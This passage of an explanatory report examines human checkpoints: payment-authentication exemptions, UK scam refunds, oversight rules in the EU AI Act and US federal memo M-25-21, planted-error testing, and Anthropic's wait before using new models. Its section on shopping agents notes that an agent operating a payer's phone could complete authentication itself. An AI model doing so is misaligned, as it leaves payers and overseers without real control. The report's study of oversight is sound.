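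If fraud rises to €70,000, the bank's rate becomes 0.07%, and the bank must immediately tell its regulator and explain how it will bring the rate down. If the rate stays above 0.06% for two quarters in a row, the bank must resume asking for authentication on payments between €100 and €250. It can keep skipping the step for smaller payments because its rate is still below 0.13%. To regain the higher limit, it needs one quarter at or below 0.06% and must show the regulator evidence of this.

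This exemption replaces the payer's confirmation with an automated check, but only while fraud stays low. Even a manager who cares only about a smooth checkout has to watch the fraud rate, because too much fraud brings the confirmation screen back. Lost checkpoints are usually hard to restore, but the rule restores this one without anyone having to argue for it. Auditors must check the method and the figures every year.

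The rule has weak points. Consult Hyperion points out that the rate measures the value of fraud, so a provider could have many small frauds and still qualify. A card payment also involves two providers, the buyer's and the shop's, and the EBA says only the one using the exemption needs a low enough rate.

Providers may also misclassify payments. In 2024, they reported about a quarter of the online card payments made without authentication as falling outside the rules. The EBA and ECB think this share is too high and want to know whether providers are applying the rules correctly. These payments had a fraud rate of roughly 0.17%, the highest of any category of unauthenticated online card payment.

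### Who pays when the step is missing

A provider that uses an exemption is liable for any unauthorized payment that follows. This may help explain why providers rarely use the fraud-rate exemption for credit transfers. The EBA and ECB attribute the low use to caution. The figures don't prove that liability is the reason, because other exemptions already cover many safe transfers, but they suggest that firms sometimes keep a confirmation step they could legally skip.

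Liability can also give a firm a reason to keep a confirmation step that protects no one. Customers bore about 85% of losses from credit transfer fraud in 2024, compared with 38% of losses from card fraud. The EBA and ECB suspect that some firms treat every authenticated transfer as one the customer authorized, which leaves the customer with the loss. Such a firm benefits from asking for confirmation even if the customer approves without reading.

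Confirmation also does little to protect a payer who has been deceived. A caller who pretends to be from the bank might persuade a man to move his savings to a "safe" account. The man sees the correct amount and recipient, and approves the payment because he believes the caller. This sort of manipulation accounted for about three-quarters of credit transfer fraud by value in 2024.

### Britain makes both banks pay

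In October 2024 the UK began requiring payment firms to reimburse many victims of these scams. The sending and receiving firms each pay half, up to a total of £85,000 per claim. The rule excludes international payments and payments to cryptocurrency exchanges. It also excludes customers who weren't careful enough, unless a vulnerability made the scam harder for them to resist. The regulator planned a limit of £415,000 but lowered it after parts of the banking industry raised concerns, according to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*. The lower limit still covers more than 99% of eligible claims in full.

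Suppose a bank flags a £10,000 transfer that has a one in 200 chance of being a scam. An employee can phone the customer at a cost of £15, and such calls stop half the scams. The call prevents £25 of expected losses, so it is worth making. But the bank's accounts include only the losses it bears, so if it goes by them, it will make the call only if it bears more than 60% of the losses.

Before the rule, many firms followed a voluntary refund code. In 2023 firms outside the code reimbursed only 17% of their customers' losses, so a typical firm outside it would have gained about £4 from the call. Under the new rule it gains up to £12.50, which is much more but still not enough. The receiving bank, which doesn't make the call, gains the other £12.50.

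A drawback of splitting the liability is that it may have reduced what some firms stand to lose on outgoing payments, since those that followed the code reimbursed 68% of losses. The advantage is that receiving banks, which generally paid nothing before, now have a reason to look for accounts that criminals use to collect stolen money.

### What the first year showed

Losses to these scams were about 21% lower in the rule's first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the UK regulator commissioned. Liability under the rule led some firms to add human checkpoints. One firm told the evaluators that its chief executive had reviewed its fraud controls because of the rule, which it called "the main driver behind the investment", and that firm began holding riskier payments. Other firms said specialist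 staff talked to customers to counter the scammer's influence.

The evaluators also looked at the fraud figures that the regulator began publishing in October 2023 for the largest banking groups. This policy made scam losses public but didn't make anyone pay for them. Firms compared themselves with their rivals, but few said the figures had led them to do more to prevent fraud. Publicizing a harm can therefore have little effect on the people who decide about a checkpoint, perhaps because the harm doesn't affect their budget.

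It is less certain how much of the fall in losses the rule caused. The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group. Frontier Economics notes that the evaluation did not cover a separate law on delaying payments, and holds under that law may also have stopped some scams. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their payments cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by 23% at most. Frontier Economics takes this as a sign that the incentives worked. That is plausible, but firms with unusually bad figures in one period often improve in the next anyway.

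UK Finance, the banks' trade association, objects that the evaluation undercounts romance and investment scams, which victims may take months or years to notice. The evaluators counted only scams that victims reported within six months, both before and after the rule. This makes the two periods comparable but provides little evidence about scams that take longer to notice. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* attributes the whole fall to the policy, which is more than the evaluation can show.

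The net benefit is also uncertain. Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on preventing fraud and handling claims, which leaves a gain of £17 million to £29 million. The evaluators then added £18 million for slower scams the rule may have prevented, and subtracted £39 million in case it had pushed criminals toward international payments. With these adjustments, the result ranges from a loss of £4 million to a gain of £8 million. The evaluators still think the policy probably did more good than harm, since scams might otherwise have increased.

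These totals exclude the cost of delaying honest customers. The evaluators found more friction, mostly for riskier payments, but no clear evidence that people used bank transfers less. The regulator planned to begin a formal consultation on the policy in December 2026 (Payment Systems Regulator, *APP scams policy roadmap*, 2026).

### When an AI agent does the shopping

The European authentication rules don't mention AI agents, but they affect whether a person has to confirm an agent's purchases. Suppose someone asks an agent to find a flight to Lisbon for under €200. If it finds one for €180, the buyer can check the price and airline and approve the payment as usual. Letting the agent buy a ticket whenever the price drops is harder, because the buyer's approval has to match an exact amount and recipient, and nobody knows the amount yet.

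The rules nevertheless leave several ways for an agent to pay without a separate confirmation each time:

- The buyer can put the airline on the list of trusted recipients. That exemption has no maximum amount, so one approval could cover many purchases.
- The buyer can approve the total for a batch of payments to named shops.
- The provider can use the exemption for small payments, or the one for providers with little fraud. An agent's purchases might look unusual enough to trigger a check, at least at first.
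- The shop can collect later payments itself under an arrangement that the buyer authenticated at the start. This already accounted for 22% of the online card payments that skipped authentication in 2024.

The payer doesn't have to confirm every purchase. An agent that can operate the payer's phone and enter the password might complete the authentication itself. The provider would then record a confirmation even though no person had looked at the payment.

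The fraud-rate rule may not protect buyers from an agent's mistakes. If the agent books the right flight for the wrong week, the airline is genuine and the buyer asked for a ticket, so the provider probably won't count the payment as fraud. Such mistakes could become common without raising the fraud rate or bringing back the confirmation screen. Providers already have to record fraud separately for each exemption, and regulators could ask them to separately record refunds and complaints about purchases made by agents.

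## Rules and designs that protect human checkpoints, and the case against them

Europe's payment confirmation step survived because the law required it and made firms liable when they skipped it. Lawmakers could protect other checkpoints the same way, but they would also protect some useless ones. Critics of American government think it already has too many useless checkpoints.

### The case for less procedure

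In "The Procedure Fetish", a 2019 article in the *Michigan Law Review*, the law professor Nicholas Bagley argued that American lawyers rely too readily on procedure to make agencies legitimate and accountable. He said that people also judge a government by whether it gets things done, so an agency that takes years to write a rule may lose more trust than it gains by consulting everyone. Anyone can use the procedures, but companies with good lawyers use them most, often to delay rules they dislike. Procedures also favour the status quo, because doing nothing rarely requires one.

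Jennifer Pahlka, who founded the nonprofit Code for America, makes a related argument in her book *Recoding America* (2023). In the summer of 2020 she helped lead a team that California's governor sent to the state's unemployment office, which had a backlog of more than a million claims. Many claims were waiting for an employee to check the claimant's identity by hand. The office had hired thousands of people, but this slowed the work because experienced staff had to train them. The team recommended an online identity check for most claimants.

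The manual check delayed honest claimants and did not prevent large fraud losses elsewhere in the office. California later estimated that it had paid about $20 billion to fraudsters, mostly through an emergency federal programme that at first let people vouch for their own eligibility. Pahlka was probably right about the manual check, but the losses are a reason to put checks in better places rather than simply to have fewer.

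Bagley would keep any procedure whose benefits justify its burdens, a standard that is hard to dispute. But an office applying it has to rely on the records it has, which may leave out most of the benefits, as the invoice office's records did.

### When people can't do the overseeing

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies can make a flawed algorithm look acceptable.

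Suppose a county wants software that predicts which defendants will miss their court date, and the software is often wrong. Critics might persuade the county not to buy it. But if a rule requires a judge to review every prediction, the county can answer that the judge makes the decision. If judges then follow the software nearly every time, the rule has helped the county buy bad software and lets it blame the judges for the software's mistakes.

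Anthropic's testers approved about 86% of clearly dangerous commands in an experiment, which supports Green's argument. But people in Yan's study, who saw clearer prompts, blocked more than half of the actions that went too far. How well people oversee a system seems to depend a lot on what they see and how often they have to decide.

Green's remedy allows for this. Before the public reviews the plan, an agency would have to show that using the algorithm is appropriate and produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. This would stop the county from using the judge as an excuse. It would also take money and time. A small town could hardly run an experiment for every program it buys, though it could rely on tests from similar towns.

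Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, worries that newer rules in US states such as Maryland and Texas may also count a human's presence as human judgement. In Spatola's research, people relied more over time on systems that gave them direct answers, and then became worse at noticing even obvious errors. A test on a reviewer's first day could therefore miss the problem, so Spatola recommends testing people again after long exposure to the system.

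### The value of being able to refuse

Michael Livermore, a law professor at the University of Virginia, gives a reason to keep people in government even if they make more mistakes than software. In *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (The Regulatory Review, December 2025), he argues that liberal democracy depends on friction. Officials raise objections, demand reasons and delay orders they oppose, which makes it harder for a government to act hastily or tyrannically. An algorithm carries out orders without this resistance. Livermore therefore thinks some government functions should stay inefficient and human, and he expects this to become harder to defend as algorithms improve.

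He agrees with Green that a person's presence isn't enough. He thinks isolated workers clicking "approve" would have only formal control, because officials need colleagues to argue with and a real chance to push back.

Livermore doesn't oppose all automation either. Albania plans to let an AI system choose suppliers for government contracts worth more than a billion dollars a year, and he thinks this may be defensible in a country with a recognized corruption problem. But he points out that officials also use contracts to bring new communities into politics, and that software built to stop favouritism might stop this too. Losing bidders could reasonably see little difference between this practice and favouritism.

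The weak point of Livermore's argument is that an official who can resist an unjust order can also resist a just one. A caseworker with discretion may help a disabled claimant whose situation doesn't fit the form, or turn away a claimant they dislike. Livermore doesn't give a test for choosing which functions to protect. Decisions that take away someone's liberty, home or income would be a reasonable place to start, because an official's refusal could matter most there. His argument doesn't justify keeping a duplicate form, because nobody can use one to resist an order.

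### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act is meant to rule out nominal oversight. Its Article 14 covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants, and requires that people be able to oversee them "effectively". According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the company that supplies such a system must enable overseers to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and stay aware of automation bias. Another article requires the organization using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

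This requires more than a person's presence, because an overseer who can't override the system wouldn't meet the requirement. But it mostly concerns what people are able to do. A company might comply by having someone watch a hiring system, ready to stop it, while it rejects 500 applicants an hour without a person having to approve any of the rejections.

Article 14 does create a human checkpoint for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a list of wanted people. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. However, EU or national law can waive this requirement if it considers it disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum, which are some of the areas where a false match could do the most damage.

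It is also hard to tell whether oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests can't easily handle oversight requirements. An inspector can check that a stop button works by pressing it, but needs a different test to find out whether anyone would press it at the right moment.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on the supplier and doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. For example, a supplier's warning wouldn't have helped naviHealth's case managers, who distrusted the predictions but followed them because they had a target to meet.

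Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start applying on August 2, 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, they will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety laws.

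The main reason for the delay was practical. In 2023 the EU asked its standards bodies to write technical standards for compliance, but they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard in October 2026 and were still working on the others. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says that late standards and slow preparation by national governments had made compliance a heavier burden than expected. Not enforcing a rule is reasonable when companies can't find out how to follow it. But consultations had revealed the burden before the rule even started, when nobody could yet point to a person whom Article 14 had protected.

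The same law now requires employers only to take measures that support their staff's understanding of AI, rather than to ensure it, partly to reduce the burden on small companies. That could leave some overseers less prepared. Raposo (2026), by contrast, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are more cosmetic than real. On that view, the EU has given itself more time but has not decided how much oversight it wants.

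### What US civilian agencies must do

In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets rules for AI in federal agencies, except in national security systems. An AI use counts as "high-impact" if the output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing someone a benefit. Agencies had a year to start following minimum practices for these uses. They must test the system, assess its impact, monitor it and train the people who operate it. They must also provide suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, let people appeal to a human reviewer.

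The memorandum largely lets each agency decide what oversight is suitable. An agency could require a caseworker to approve every refusal or have somebody monitor the overall results. An appeal involves a person, but only after the decision, and only for people who are well enough and informed enough to ask for one. Agencies must also assess their operators, which could include testing whether they notice errors, but the memorandum sets no standard that operators must meet. These rules require more than nominal oversight, but they don't guarantee that a person approves a decision before it takes effect.

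An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these practices for a particular system after finding in writing that following the practice would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. An agency with a long backlog could argue that almost any delay is such an obstacle.

The chief AI officer must report waivers of safeguards to the budget office, and the agency must publish a summary of them. That makes them easier to challenge than waivers from the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board, which doesn't have to publish its decisions. But the officer's job also includes promoting the use of AI, so waiving a safeguard may make the officer look more successful.

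### Planting errors to see who notices

The laws don't specify how to make an overseer effective. Mitchell and colleagues list methods for doing so, drawn mostly from older research on automation and attention. They didn't test the whole collection in an experiment, and some methods have much better evidence than others.

One of the most useful protections is to plant known errors in the work and count how many the reviewer catches. Suppose the invoice office slips 50 false invoices into the year's payments, and the second signer catches 40 of them, or 80%. If the signer also caught eight real errors, there were probably about ten in all, and about two got through. The office would then have a rough figure for the harm the signature prevents. In the earlier model, this raises the checkpoint's visible share.

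The test used only 50 false invoices, so the signer's true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 89%. If real frauds are harder to spot than the planted ones, the signer misses a larger share of them. The test also can't measure how much fraud the signature deters.

Planted errors may keep people alert as well as measure how alert they are. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in *Nature* in 2005 that people searching images for a target missed it 7% of the time when half the images contained one, and 30% of the time when only one in a hundred did. Airport X-ray machines already insert pictures of weapons into images of real luggage, partly for this reason. Because people miss fewer targets when targets are common, an inspector who plants many errors in one week will probably overestimate how careful people are for the rest of the year.

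False invoices take up fairly little of the signer's time. Checking 50 a year at five minutes each would take about four hours. Somebody also has to make sure the office never pays the ones the signer approves. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that someone who misses an error could take a break, change tasks or get more training.

Once the catch rate matters, though, people can find ways to raise it without improving the review. A manager who wants a good result can plant obvious errors. Reviewers may learn what the fakes look like, or reject anything slightly odd, which delays honest suppliers. The office could reduce these problems by having an outsider plant the errors and by counting false alarms too, but it couldn't eliminate them.

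Other measures are even easier to game. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as much. A reviewer who knows about this can leave each page open for another minute while checking email. They also warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the data for performance reviews. Reviewers would then have another score to protect.

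### Fewer decisions, and better reasons to make them carefully

An institution can also reserve its reviewers' attention for decisions that need it. Mitchell and colleagues propose setting out in advance what an AI agent may do alone, then having it finish a sensible unit of work and show all the changes together. An agent updating 300 benefit records could present the updates as one batch, but stop for separate approval before cancelling anyone's payments.

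The evidence for this is mixed. Users of coding agents reject plans much more often than individual actions, but in Yan's study people who saw fewer prompts were no better at catching bad ones. One wrong change is also easy to miss in a batch with 299 correct ones, and reviewing finished work can't undo an email or a bank transfer. An agency should therefore keep a separate checkpoint for actions it can't reverse.

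Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody who oversees a system should benefit from approving its output. Meta did nearly the opposite when it let product teams confirm their own compliance with privacy requirements.

Good experimental evidence supports separating the two roles. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory was within the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of this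 came from the pay alone. It also concerned audits rather than approvals, but approvers face much the same temptation to please whoever pays them.

A reviewer who gains nothing from approval may delay it too long, as the FDA may have done before 1992. An independent reviewer also knows less about the product than the team that built it and needs time to learn.

Mitchell and colleagues would also drop output targets that discourage careful checking. Under the multitask model, this should help, and patent examiners did grant more patents when promotion gave them less time for each one. But reviewers without any target might be slow, and moving the deadline from individuals to the whole agency won't necessarily relieve the time pressure. The FDA's deadline applied to the agency, and approvals still bunched just before it. Perhaps the clock should stop while a reviewer looks into a specific problem,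 though some reviewers would then cite a problem whenever they needed more time.

Finally, people need to stay able to do the work themselves. Mitchell and colleagues suggest regular practice without AI, so that somebody still understands the task well enough to check the AI's work. The institution loses some output every time staff practise, and the benefit isn't obvious until the AI makes a serious mistake.

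Breaks, changes of task, separate roles and planted errors have an advantage over telling people to concentrate. Mitchell and colleagues point out that these methods don't depend on a tired reviewer's judgement at that moment. An organization can schedule them in advance.

### Protected money and waivers that expire

A checkpoint can also disappear because nobody pays for it. Sahoo would have the constitution protect the budgets of institutions that focus on prevention, so that politicians could change them only with a supermajority, and would require slow human deliberation for some major decisions. Sahoo acknowledges that this would waste money and time, and accepts the waste in order to preserve people's ability to govern.

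The evidence is limited. In Sahoo's simulation, which uses assumed rates, milder measures such as registers for contesting decisions delay the point of no return by roughly 10 to 15 years. Sahoo gives no comparable result for the protected budgets.

A locked budget would also protect useless checks. A safer rule would protect funding for finding out which checks work, such as the budget of the Pentagon's operational test office. That office costs far less than the programmes it tests, and its findings could support removing a check as well as keeping one.

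Expiry dates on waivers address the problem, described earlier, that lost checkpoints tend to stay lost. If a waiver lapses after a year, the people who want to keep skipping the check have to make their case, rather than the people who want it back.

In the earlier calculation, an institution that dropped a fifth of its standing checks each year eventually kept only 20% of them. If it dropped them at the same rate, but only by granting one-year waivers, and renewed half of the waivers, about 71% of the checks would be in place in the long run. If it renewed 90% of the waivers, only a third of the checks would be in place, and if it renewed 95%, the share would again be 20%. So the benefit depends on someone seriously reviewing each renewal.

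Each renewal also takes staff time, and an office that must renew 400 waivers every January will probably approve them in bulk, which would make the renewal itself a checkpoint in name only. Longer terms for low-risk waivers would leave staff more time for the serious ones. An agency could require evidence for each renewal, such as a count of the errors that got through while the check was suspended.

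### Anthropic's two-week wait

AI companies can also add delays to their own work. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, the work of making later models more powerful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that AI developers need to slow down enough to get through a dangerous period safely. One danger he has in mind is AI that builds its own successors without people understanding or intervening.

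The wait gives people time to find a reason to stop, but it isn't a human checkpoint by itself, because it ends after a set time rather than when a person approves. A problem that takes three weeks to appear would not be caught during the wait. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also given outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, access to its models much like an employee's. The evaluators' value will depend on what happens when they object.

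Lifland (2026), a critic at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that a 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four. This assumes that the wait stays in place throughout the period of rapid progress. Amodei has proposed a law that would start with a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These figures are the middle values of very wide ranges, from a model of events that haven't happened.

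Lifland calls the 14 days "non-negligible" and likes the idea of practising this kind of delay, but wants a longer one. In the same model, Anthropic's separate decision to postpone training its next AI system by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the company's research continues. Lifland thinks even the longer delay is far too short without an international agreement, since making very advanced AI safe might take many years.

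Amodei hopes that other companies will copy Anthropic's precautions. But until a law requires the wait, Anthropic can end it whenever it likes, and may be more tempted to as development speeds up. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports an outside group's finding that the company is developing its AI twice as fast as a year earlier. Researchers who must wait 14 days to use each new frontier model spend a quarter of their time waiting if one arrives every eight weeks, and half if one arrives every four.
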